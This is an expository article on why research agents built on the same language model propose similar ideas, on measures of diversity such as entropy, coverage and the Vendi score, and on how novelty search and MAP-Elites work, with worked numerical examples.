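# Quality-diversity and novelty search for keeping automated research diverse

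## Why research agents built on one model propose similar work

Novelty search and quality-diversity are automated search methods that reward variety. An ordinary search keeps the highest-scoring candidate and tries to improve it. Novelty search keeps candidates that differ from earlier ones, whether or not they are closer to a goal. Quality-diversity methods look for many different solutions, each good of its kind. Both come from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows mutation and selection from biology. Developers now apply them to AI systems that generate research ideas, because such systems tend to repeat themselves.

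Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment and draws one at random, so the same request can give different replies. Developers set those probabilities first by pretraining the model to predict an enormous body of text, then by post-training it on example answers and ratings until it works as an assistant. A research agent combines a language model with tools, such as a literature search or a code editor, and a control program that calls the model repeatedly. It proposes research and may also run it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as autonomous if it selects its own next action within at least one stage of research.

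A proposal here means one concrete research idea, with its problem, approach and plan. A direction is a problem and a way of attacking it, and can include many proposals. A population is a set of research agents or the set of proposals they produce. Many populations have a coordinator, which is a program, model or person that assigns work or decides what to keep. The coordinating agent in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), for example, has instructions to withhold the favoured hypothesis from the other agents early on, keep a register of approaches, and redirect agents that converge.

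### Duplicated work

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents rewriting a library that reads XML files, all from the same starting code. A coordinator had proposed a different task for each agent, but the researchers withheld the proposals. All three agents wrote the same missing feature, and none improved the score. In each of two repeat runs, the agents again all chose the same feature as one another. In another system, whose agents shared notes, two agents both built the same two features within 13 minutes, the second after one of them had posted a note claiming the task. Each choice was sensible for an agent working alone, and the waste is visible only when the agents are considered together. These examples come from single runs, so they don't show how often agents duplicate work.

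Language models repeat research ideas as well as code. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) reports generating 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics, of which a similarity test marked all but about 200 per topic as duplicates. Tailoring the request to different people does not fully prevent this repetition. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), one model suggested a direction to each of 24 researchers, and two pairs received similar suggestions, all about measuring uncertainty in clinical images.

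### How alike the models are

The best-known evidence concerns open-ended requests in general. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models 100 such requests, repeating each request 50 times. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared pairs of replies by cosine similarity, which approaches 1 for near-identical texts. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn that mixing models may add little variety if their training overlaps.

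Two replies can score 0.8 for similarity even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed 0.8. The original paper, by Jiang and colleagues, had compared its pairs only with replies to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11 because they share no topic. Some of the convergence is real, since the original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs do. Jiang and colleagues had also described metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. In 2,150 replies that Jiang's team shared, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90% and weaving in about 3%, along with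 dozens of other, rarer comparisons.

Neither team had a human baseline, so neither could show that the models' output was more homogeneous than people's. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides such a baseline for a much simpler task. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with published human data. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of model replies and 36% of people's first responses. The human data came from American undergraduates in about 2004 who followed a different procedure, so the size of the gap is approximate.

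*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether using different models makes research proposals more varied. It gave 12 models published papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend them. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models, instead of ten from one, raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. These figures are probably too low, and may also understate the gain, because they are calculated from embeddings and hypotheses about the same paper share its vocabulary. Even so, using different models looks like a weak remedy.

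### Where the convergence comes from

Copies of a single model have identical weights, the numbers that training fixes, so the same prompt gives every copy the same probabilities. A hundred agents that start from the same prompt therefore all sample from one distribution. Running them separately makes the samples independent, but the distribution still favors the same ideas. This explains why ideas from independent sessions tend to be less diverse than ideas from independent people, a pattern described in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

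Part of the lopsidedness comes from the published record, which is much the same in every model's training text. Bisht and colleagues argue that this record favours positive results and prevailing theory and omits failed attempts. An agent looking for a new solid battery electrolyte may then keep returning to the few material families that dominate the literature. Bisht and colleagues raise this as a concern but did not test it. Parikh found evidence, in a simpler setting, that models favour certain answers even before post-training. He compared the probabilities that open models gave to the leading answers in each category before any post-training. The answer most common across all 105 models already ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance.

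Post-training narrows the outputs further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks output diversity across 15 tasks in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. Training one version on worked reasoning written by two other models removed 62% of its original diversity of meaning. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% at the same stage and another 23% when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The two versions finished with 38% and 34% of their original diversity. Variants that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. But meanings converged while wording stayed as varied as before or became more so, which means a hundred proposals can look different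 and still contain only a handful of ideas.

Shared prompts also make agents' work more similar. Agents in a population commonly receive the same task description and often the same retrieved papers. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that relying heavily on retrieved literature pulls ideas towards well-covered clusters. An instruction to be original is also a shared prompt, and agents that receive it can still produce similar ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) found that 219,655 agent ideas were more concentrated than human papers, although every system they tested had been instructed to be novel. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, he got more kinds of fruit than before, but 44% of the answers were durian.

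Agents built on one model start to propose different work once their histories differ, because each agent's results enter its prompt and change the probabilities of what it proposes next. In one experiment in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried to improve the same program without seeing one another's work. Those that got past the starting plateau followed separate paths and ended with best versions that were incompatible with one another.

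### What a hundred proposals cover

A model that concentrates its proposals on a few research directions will rarely propose any particular one of the others. Suppose a model can propose 100 directions for some problem, and ten of them equally share 80% of its proposals, at 8% each. The other ninety equally share the remaining 20%, so each gets about 0.22%, or one proposal in 450.

A direction with probability p is absent from N independent proposals with probability (1 − p)^N. Adding up the chances of presence gives the average number of different directions covered:

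expected directions = sum over all directions of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Suppose agents built on one model independently propose work from 100 possible directions, and each proposal has an 8% chance of landing on each of ten common directions, with the remaining 20% split evenly among ninety rare ones. In 100 proposals, each common direction is almost certain to appear (1 − 0.92^100 is above 0.999), while each rare direction has a probability of about 0.2. The proposals therefore cover about 28 directions, ten common and 18 rare. If all 100 directions were equally likely, they would cover about 63. Adding agents increases coverage slowly, since 200 proposals cover about 42 directions and it takes 1,000 to cover about 90.

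A coordinator can do better by discarding any proposal in a direction already taken and asking again. A hundred accepted proposals can then cover all hundred directions, but getting them takes about 2,300 draws on average, most of which are discarded. If one particular rare direction matters, finding it still takes about 450 draws, because discarding duplicates does not change the model's probabilities.

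Banning common directions in the prompt does change how often the model proposes the rare ones. If the model followed a ban on the ten common directions perfectly and kept proposing the others in their old proportions, the chance of each rare direction would rise from 1 in 450 to 1 in 90. In practice, the less common proposals are not spread this evenly. In Parikh's census of models, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard, so banning the most common answer mostly increases the second most common one.

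Drawing more proposals will never produce a direction that has probability zero, because its term in the sum is 1 − 1^N, which is zero for every N. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but one chance in a billion is effectively zero for a laboratory that can afford only a few thousand proposals. Some common sampling settings also discard the least likely tokens at each step, which reduces these tiny probabilities to exactly zero.

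### Spread and reach

"More diverse" can therefore mean two things. Spread is how much the proposals in a population differ from one another. Reach is whether the population includes directions its model would hardly ever propose unaided. Making the hundred directions equally likely, which raises the number covered from 28 to 63, mainly increases spread. A proposal in a 101st direction, one with a probability near zero, increases reach, even if the other 99 proposals are near-copies of each other. The line between the two depends on how many proposals the model makes. A hundred unaided proposals have a one-in-five chance of including any given rare direction from the example, while a thousand have about a nine-in-ten chance.

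How much of a field agents appear to cover also depends on how finely one divides research into directions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' ideas with recent human papers. The agents covered the community's tasks and methods when these were counted separately, but on task-method pairs, even the population labelled FRONTIER reached only about half the human papers' coverage. The gap alone does not show whether those agents would propose the missing pairs rarely or practically never.

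The central question about diversity objectives is whether they extend reach, or only distribute agents more evenly over what their shared model already favours.

The case for "only spread" rests on the limits of selection. Bisht and colleagues point out that critique and re-ranking only reorder samples the model has already produced, and don't make it more likely to produce the kinds that post-training has made rare. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice. Models often write nearly the same program over and over, and the paper concludes that better selection will help only so much until agents propose more varied solutions. Karouzos and colleagues go further and argue that changes made at the time of use alone cannot repair the loss. Their experiment is too narrow to support that claim, because the only such change they tested was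 suppressing the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request on 15 models, and all five raised the measured diversity. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable replies to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change they could not distinguish from chance, so the result shows more spread but little sign of reach.

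A search may reach directions that the model rarely proposes, because it can build on what it finds. Suppose that a direction lies three steps from the model's usual proposals, and that each step has a probability of one in ten once the previous one is in the prompt. Drawing all three at once succeeds one time in 1,000. A search that stores each step and continues from there needs about ten draws per step, or thirty in all. The diverging agents in *AutoScientists* are consistent with this explanation, though the experiment does not show that their model could not have proposed the same end points directly. The saving requires that the model can propose each step and that the search keeps the first two steps even if neither improves the score.

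## Measuring how varied a set of research proposals is

Evaluations of research agents usually score each proposal separately for novelty, soundness or feasibility, then average the scores. This average cannot show whether the proposals are becoming less varied. Replacing a hundred different proposals with a hundred copies of the best one would raise it. Comparing each proposal with the published literature doesn't help either, because every copy of a new idea would still count as new.

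In *AlphaIdeaBench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran eight published research agents on the same model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and had a judge score each proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve dimensions. Every agent averaged between 4.02 and 4.31. On 50 of the 100 tasks, the agents could choose among open problems listed in a survey article. The most popular problem in each survey drew 59.4% of their choices, a concentration that none of the twelve scores could measure. Chance accounts for part of that figure, since eight agents choosing at random among four problems would put about 44% of their choices on the most popular one. When Zhou and colleagues kept one agent design and varied the model instead, the share fell to 40.4%. That comparison is hard to interpret because the design they kept usually combines several listed problems in one proposal, which may spread the choices regardless of the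 model.

### Four measures

A measure can detect narrowing only if it takes the whole set of proposals as input. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). Common measures combine these components in different ways.

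Mean pairwise cosine distance is the one researchers use most. A program converts each proposal into an embedding e, scaled to length 1, so that the product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. For n proposals,

mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × sum over all pairs of (1 − e_i · e_j)

This needs no list of research directions, so it is cheap to calculate for thousands of proposals.

Shannon entropy needs labels. A person or a model first assigns every proposal to a direction. If p_i is the share of proposals in direction i, then

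H = − sum over directions of p_i × ln p_i

effective number of directions = exp(H)

The effective number is the number of equally common directions that would have the same entropy as the set. A set with 90% of its proposals in one direction and 10% in another has an effective number of 1.38.

Coverage is the share of a reference list that the population includes at all:

coverage = directions with at least one proposal / directions on the list

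Coverage ignores balance, so a direction with one proposal counts as much as a direction with ninety. But it is the only one of the four measures that can detect a missing direction, because the other three are calculated only from proposals already in the population. Coverage is measured against a list of directions, so the result depends on who wrote the list.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, wanted an effective number that needs no labels. Their method puts the similarity of every pair of proposals into an n × n table K, with 1 for each proposal's similarity to itself. It then calculates the eigenvalues λ of K/n. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and play the part that the shares p_i play in Shannon entropy:

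Vendi score = exp(− sum of λ_i × ln λ_i)

The score is n when all the proposals are completely dissimilar and 1 when they are all identical.

Suppose a population has ten proposals in two groups of five. Proposals within a group are identical, and the two groups have nothing in common, so their similarity is 0. Of the 45 pairs, 20 lie within a group at distance 0 and 25 lie across groups at distance 1, which gives a mean distance of 25/45, or 0.56. Half the proposals are in each direction, so H is ln 2 and the effective number is 2. K/10 has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and eight of zero, so the Vendi score is also 2. The same arithmetic for other sets of ten gives:

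| Ten proposals | Mean distance | Directions present | Effective number from labels | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine identical, one unrelated | 0.20 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Two groups of five | 0.56 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Five groups of two | 0.89 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two groups of five, reworded | 0.64 | 2 | 2 | 3.9 |

Mean distance becomes less informative as a population grows more varied. Going from five directions to ten adds only 0.11 to it. Friedman and Dieng cite this loss of sensitivity as one reason to prefer an effective number, which doubles when the number of directions doubles.

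Mean distance is also a poor target for a search to maximise. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed 16 points in a unit square. Spreading them evenly gave a mean distance of 0.71, while placing four on each corner gave 0.91, the highest value possible. A system that rewarded agents for mean distance could therefore end up with a few extreme ideas, each repeated many times. The Vendi score can fall when a point moves away from the others. In one of their examples with three points, this lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916. They found that no existing measure rises when any distance grows, penalises duplicates and changes smoothly. They constructed two that do all three, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

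A set of proposals can have a low average similarity even if it contains a few duplicates. In the pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, some of the 24 suggestions repeated one another, but their mean pairwise similarity was only 0.316. Twenty-four suggestions make 276 pairs, so even two pairs of exact copies would raise the mean by only about 0.005. Listing each proposal's nearest neighbour would reveal the duplicates immediately.

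Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They changed variety, balance or disparity in five steps while holding the other two fixed, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. Graph entropy, which is computed from a network built over the embeddings, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. No measure responded to only one of the three components, so a change in a score doesn't show which component changed. Results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance, for example, tracked both variety and balance weakly with one model but reasonably well with another. Research proposals are much longer than single sentences, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

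### New wording, same directions

The last row of the table shows how rewording can inflate measured diversity. The agents rephrase the proposals in the two groups of five identical ones, so that the similarity between proposals in the same group falls from 1 to 0.8. The population still contains two directions, but the mean distance rises from 0.56 to 0.64. The Vendi score, although more sophisticated, rises much more, from 2 to 3.9, because the small differences in wording create eight new eigenvalues of 0.02, which together add a lot of entropy.

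Shared vocabulary causes the opposite error, because it gives unrelated ideas a similarity well above zero. If the two groups of identical proposals had a similarity of 0.6 to each other, their Vendi score would be 1.65 instead of 2. A Vendi score calculated from embeddings is therefore best for comparing populations that address the same topic in the same format, not for counting directions.

Both errors occur in real data. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* describes two people who both suggested eating plenty of fruit, but in different words, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. Two ideas from a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Embeddings may therefore exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than a model's.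 *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that model ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five datasets it compared, and that their average similarity was 0.09 higher. That comparison used pairwise cosine similarity, so differences in wording could account for some of the gap.

Labels avoid the problem of wording, but they require decisions about what to count. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 750 metaphors for time by what each compared time to. When they counted every comparison in every reply, the effective number was 6.23. It fell to 1.86 when they kept only the 617 replies that committed to a single metaphor, because other replies had offered several. An effective number near 2 can mean either two equally common directions or one dominant direction with many rare ones, so the largest share is worth reporting too. Among the 617 replies, 85.1%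 compared time to a river. For research proposals, a judge can compare the parts separately, as in *IdeaTaste*, which checks whether two proposals agree on their problem, motivation, approach and plan.

### Tang and Yang's comparison with human papers

The largest comparison of agents' research ideas with human papers uses embeddings. Tang and Yang grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Within these areas, they drew 11,520 sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Each agent received the titles and abstracts of one set and had to propose a new idea.

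Tang and Yang tested five agent frameworks, the control programs that direct how a model develops an idea. The simplest, Zero-shot, makes a single request to the model. AI Scientist has the model criticise and revise its idea over five rounds. ResearchAgent develops a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, scoring the candidates at each stage. Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student". Co-Scientist, which they rebuilt from a published description, generates competing hypotheses, compares them in a tournament and revises the highest-ranked ones. All except Zero-shot could search for more papers, but only those available when the seeds appeared.

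Each framework ran on five models: Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-4-14B, Qwen3-35B and GPT-5.4. About 94% of the 232,800 runs produced a usable idea. Gemma then extracted the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, and an embedding model converted these extracts into vectors.

Tang and Yang call the mean pairwise cosine distance within a research area "exploration breadth". It averaged 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The human papers were the seed papers, sampled so that both collections were the same size. The agents' ideas were also more concentrated when measured by their distance from the centre of their area.

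To see how far the agents had moved from their starting point, Tang and Yang averaged the embeddings of the five seed papers, scaled the result to length 1 and called it c. An idea with embedding e then has

distance from seeds = 1 − e · c

The agents' ideas averaged 0.322, while later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds averaged 0.410. A third measure was the share of "frontier" keywords, the top 10% most frequent in the field the following year, that appeared in each collection. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of them, and the human follow-on papers covered 36.5%.

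| Framework | Breadth | Distance from seeds | Frontier keywords, agents | Frontier keywords, human papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% | 37.7% |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% | 36.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% | 33.6% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 | | |

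No framework matched the human papers on any of the three measures, and none beat the other frameworks on all three. ResearchAgent had the greatest breadth but covered the fewest frontier keywords. Zero-shot stayed closest to its seeds but covered the most keywords. Agent Laboratory moved furthest from the seeds, but its ideas were the most similar to one another, so its agents seem to have moved in similar directions. Co-Scientist's tournament of competing hypotheses gave it the second-highest breadth, 0.036 below the human papers.

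The agents' ideas had less breadth than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, with gaps from 0.023 in physics to 0.047 in engineering. In mathematics, the agents' ideas were 0.008 more spread out, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but they still stayed closer to the seeds and covered fewer frontier keywords than the human papers.

Different frameworks and different models produced overlapping ideas. The average distance was 0.572 between ideas from different frameworks and 0.570 between ideas from different models, only slightly above the 0.554 between ideas from a single framework. In a large pool drawn equally from all five frameworks, four in five pairs of ideas would come from different frameworks, so the average distance would be about 0.568. Mixing frameworks would therefore close roughly a third of the gap with human papers.

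When the agents departed from their seed papers, they mostly changed the method. A model compared each idea with its five seed papers and classified 90.4% of the ideas as introducing a new method, but only 10.5% as addressing a new research question. Tang and Yang also estimated each idea's impact from the citations of the 20 human papers nearest to it. The agents' ideas scored 0.387 and human follow-on papers scored 0.492. This estimate is weak evidence, because its correlation with actual citations was only 0.155 when Tang and Yang tested it on human papers.

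### What else could produce the gap

Agents that start from the same papers might propose similar ideas. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, using 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. They gave models either no papers or eight papers chosen by one of five retrieval strategies. Ideas that came from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers. But when they pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five strategies increased diversity, by 10.2% to 18.1%. The fifth strategy, which chose the most similar sets, left diversity about the same. Average scores for quality and novelty changed much less than diversity did, so scoring each idea separately would have missed most of the effect.

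Tang and Yang had about 74 seed sets per area on average, so few of the pairs in their breadth figure can have come from the same five papers. Shared seeds therefore explain little of the gap directly. They could still matter indirectly if each idea blended its five papers, since a blend tends to lie nearer the centre of an area than any single paper. Wang and colleagues found evidence against much blending by removing one paper at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions for the same idea changed. In 79.3% of ideas, the most influential papers for the idea's four parts (motivation, core idea, approach and validation) were only one or two of the eight.

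The seeds are a bigger problem for the distance result. An agent reads all five abstracts and is told to build on them, while a human paper enters the comparison if it cites just one of the five, perhaps only for a dataset. So the human paper will usually be further from the average of all five, even if its authors were no more adventurous. The results by framework fit this explanation, because Zero-shot, the only framework that was given only the seeds, stayed closest to them.

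Four of the five models are small, with between 8 and 35 billion weights. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 runs, about 1% of the total, all with seed papers from 2022. Its breadth was 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, the widest gap of any model. There is therefore no sign in this study that a more capable model would produce more varied ideas, though one model in one year isn't enough to settle the question. GPT-5.4 covered 7.3% of frontier keywords, and the matching human papers covered 14.2%. Both figures are probably low because coverage grows with the number of documents and this comparison had far fewer.

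Models also change quickly. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on 2026 versions of the same four model families. The newer versions produced more varied proposals when given no papers, and supplying papers now slightly reduced diversity on average instead of raising it.

Gemma extracts the question and method from every text, which removes some differences in style and makes Tang and Yang's comparison fairer than one based on raw text. But an average distance can't distinguish a set of ideas that has collapsed from one that has barely narrowed. Suppose that ideas in different directions are 0.599 apart, the average for the human papers, and that ideas in the same direction are identical. The mean is then 0.554 if 7.5% of pairs share a direction, which happens when ideas fall evenly into about 13 directions. The mean would also be 0.554 if every idea had its own direction and all the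 distances were 7.5% shorter. An effective number computed from labels would distinguish the two cases, but Tang and Yang don't report one.

The choice of human baseline also matters. Published papers come from many research groups with their own equipment, data and training, and they report ideas that held up when carried out. The agents had five abstracts and a search tool. Published papers are the right comparison for deciding whether agents can stand in for a research community. Testing whether a language model is inherently narrower than a person would need a group of people who read the same abstracts and proposed ideas on the spot, which the study did not have.

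The frontier result needs a different caution because it measures agreement with what researchers did next. Its keywords are the most frequent ones of the following year, so a population that pursued promising directions everyone else had overlooked would score badly. The breadth figure, which measures spread, is better evidence of narrowing, but it does not show whether the agents could have reached the missing directions with more attempts or a different search.

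## How novelty search and MAP-Elites work

Novelty search and MAP-Elites change what a search finds by changing which earlier candidates it builds on, while still producing new candidates in the usual way. Both are forms of evolutionary search, a loop that makes altered copies of existing candidates, tests the copies and chooses which ones to copy next. That choice normally depends on a fitness function, a formula that scores how close each candidate comes to a goal. The original experiments used simulated robots and small neural networks, so researchers could see exactly what each candidate did.

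### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, replaced the fitness function with a score for being different. The researcher first chooses a descriptor, the traits by which two candidates count as alike. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the point where each robot ended its run. A candidate's novelty is its mean distance from its k nearest neighbours:

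novelty(x) = (1/k) × sum of dist(x, neighbour) over the k nearest neighbours

Here dist is the distance between two descriptors. The neighbours come from both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. In a smaller example with k = 2, earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 metres along a corridor. A new robot that stops at 2 metres has two neighbours at distance 0, so it scores 0. One that stops at 6 metres is 3 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 3. One that stops at 14 metres scores (5 + 11)/2, or 8. The calculation does not use the position of the exit.

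Using only the nearest neighbours avoids a problem with mean pairwise distance, which can reward a population for clustering at a few extremes. With k = 15, a robot in a group of 16 identical ones scores zero, however far away the other robots are.

A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. In the 2008 experiments, the threshold started at 3.0, fell by 5% if 2,500 tests passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. Without an archive, novelty would be measured only against the current population, so the search could leave an area and later drift back to it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries, with each new entry replacing the oldest, and the search worked as well as before.

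### The deceptive maze

In the maze experiment, a neural network steered each robot using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. The networks started small, and mutation changed their connection strengths and occasionally added a connection or a node. Each robot had 400 time steps and solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

Lehman and Stanley tested three searches on two mazes: novelty search, a search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line, and a search that chose parents at random. They ran each search 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 tests per run. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one could score better on distance than a robot partway along the real route. Researchers call an objective deceptive when following it leads a search away from a solution.

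| How the search chose parents | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 tests to solve the medium maze, while goal-directed search, which rewards closeness to the goal, needed 56,334. On the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than choosing at random.

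All three versions used the same mutations and differed only in which robots they copied. In the hard maze, that difference raised the success rate from 10% under random selection to almost 100%. Selection cannot supply a step that mutation never makes, but it determines which steps accumulate, so it does more than reorder what mutation already produces.

Lehman and Stanley found a smaller advantage in a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, and those from a search that rewarded distance covered 2.88 metres.

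### Why ignoring the goal can help

The right route through the hard maze first leads away from the goal, so a search that rewards closeness to the goal discards robots that start along that route and keeps the ones in dead ends. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate results that a solution builds on "stepping stones", and argue that these often don't resemble the solution. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, where the direct approach of pulling the fingers apart achieves nothing and the way out is to push them together, which looks like a step backwards.

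Novelty search keeps anything sufficiently different, so it keeps stepping stones without needing a way to identify them. It also tends to move from simple behaviour to more capable behaviour. For example, a robot can crash in only a limited number of places. Once the archive contains most of them, a robot can earn a high score only by avoiding walls for long enough to stop somewhere new.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* extends the argument to ambitious goals, claiming that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score indicates which way to go. In slides for a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Stanley applied the idea to people, arguing that it is in your interest for others not to follow the path you think is right, since they may lay the stepping stones for your own discoveries. The robot experiments do not test that claim, but it is a reason to want researchers to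 explore different directions even when one looks best.

The goal-directed search would have had a better objective if it had scored robots by the distance they still had to drive instead of straight-line distance, which ignores walls. Every step along the right route would then have improved the score. But calculating the driving distance requires a map of the maze. In research, the equivalent would be knowing in advance which partial results lead to the answer.

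A stronger objection is that the descriptor gave the search useful information about the task. Lehman and Stanley withheld the goal itself, but they described each robot by its end position, and a search that keeps finding new end points in a closed maze will eventually reach the goal. Their own experiments show how much the choice of descriptor matters. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path, instead of only the last, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a coarse four-by-four grid, which left only 16 distinct behaviours, made the search about three times slower. When they used closeness to the goal as the descriptor and rewarded robots for reaching new values of it, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That descriptor treats all points at the same distance from the goal as identical, so a robot on the right route can count as a repeat of one in a dead end.

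### Endless useless novelty

Novelty search works poorly when there are unlimited ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, which let robots wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-directed search in 2 of 100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A robot could earn a high novelty score by stopping at a new point in the empty space, without learning to avoid walls. Research proposals are more like the open maze than the closed one, because anyone can combine two unrelated topics into an idea that nobody has written down, and most such ideas are worthless.

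Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution once it has found one, because a slightly better version of the same behaviour is not new. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its best results with an ordinary goal-directed search.

A possible remedy for useless novelty is a minimal criterion, a basic test that a candidate must pass before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley draw the idea from natural evolution, in which organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce. In the open maze, a candidate might have to finish inside the original walls. A research proposal might have to contain an idea that an experiment could disprove. The test has to be lenient, because a strict one would discard stepping stones, as a deceptive objective does. At least one early candidate also has to pass, or the search has nothing to build on.

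Another remedy keeps a measure of quality but compares each candidate only with similar ones. Mouret and Clune (2015) explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that a single contest for speed between butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers would not produce the fastest of each kind. Novelty search with local competition, an earlier method by Lehman and Stanley, gives each candidate two scores, one for its novelty and one based on how it performs against its nearest neighbours. A robot that is slow overall can therefore survive if it is faster than similar robots.

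### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune simplified local competition by fixing the niches in advance. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few traits, then divides each trait into ranges, which produces a grid. The algorithm fills the grid as follows:

1. Generate some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its traits. If several land in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
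3. Test the copy to measure its traits and its performance.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it outperforms the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the candidates are robots, performance is speed, and the traits are height (short or tall) and weight (light, medium or heavy), so the grid has six cells. The search starts with four random robots. Two of them are short and light, with speeds of 3 and 5, so only the faster one stays. The table shows the grid over four rounds, with a dash for an empty cell.

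| Event | Short, light | Short, medium | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, medium | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the random start | 5 | 2 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Copy of the short, light robot is short and light with speed 4: discard | 5 | 2 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Copy of the tall, heavy robot is tall and medium with speed 3: store | 5 | 2 | – | – | 3 | 1 |
| Copy of the tall, medium robot is short and medium with speed 4: replace | 5 | 4 | – | – | 3 | 1 |
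| Copy of the short, medium robot is short and heavy with speed 2: store | 5 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |

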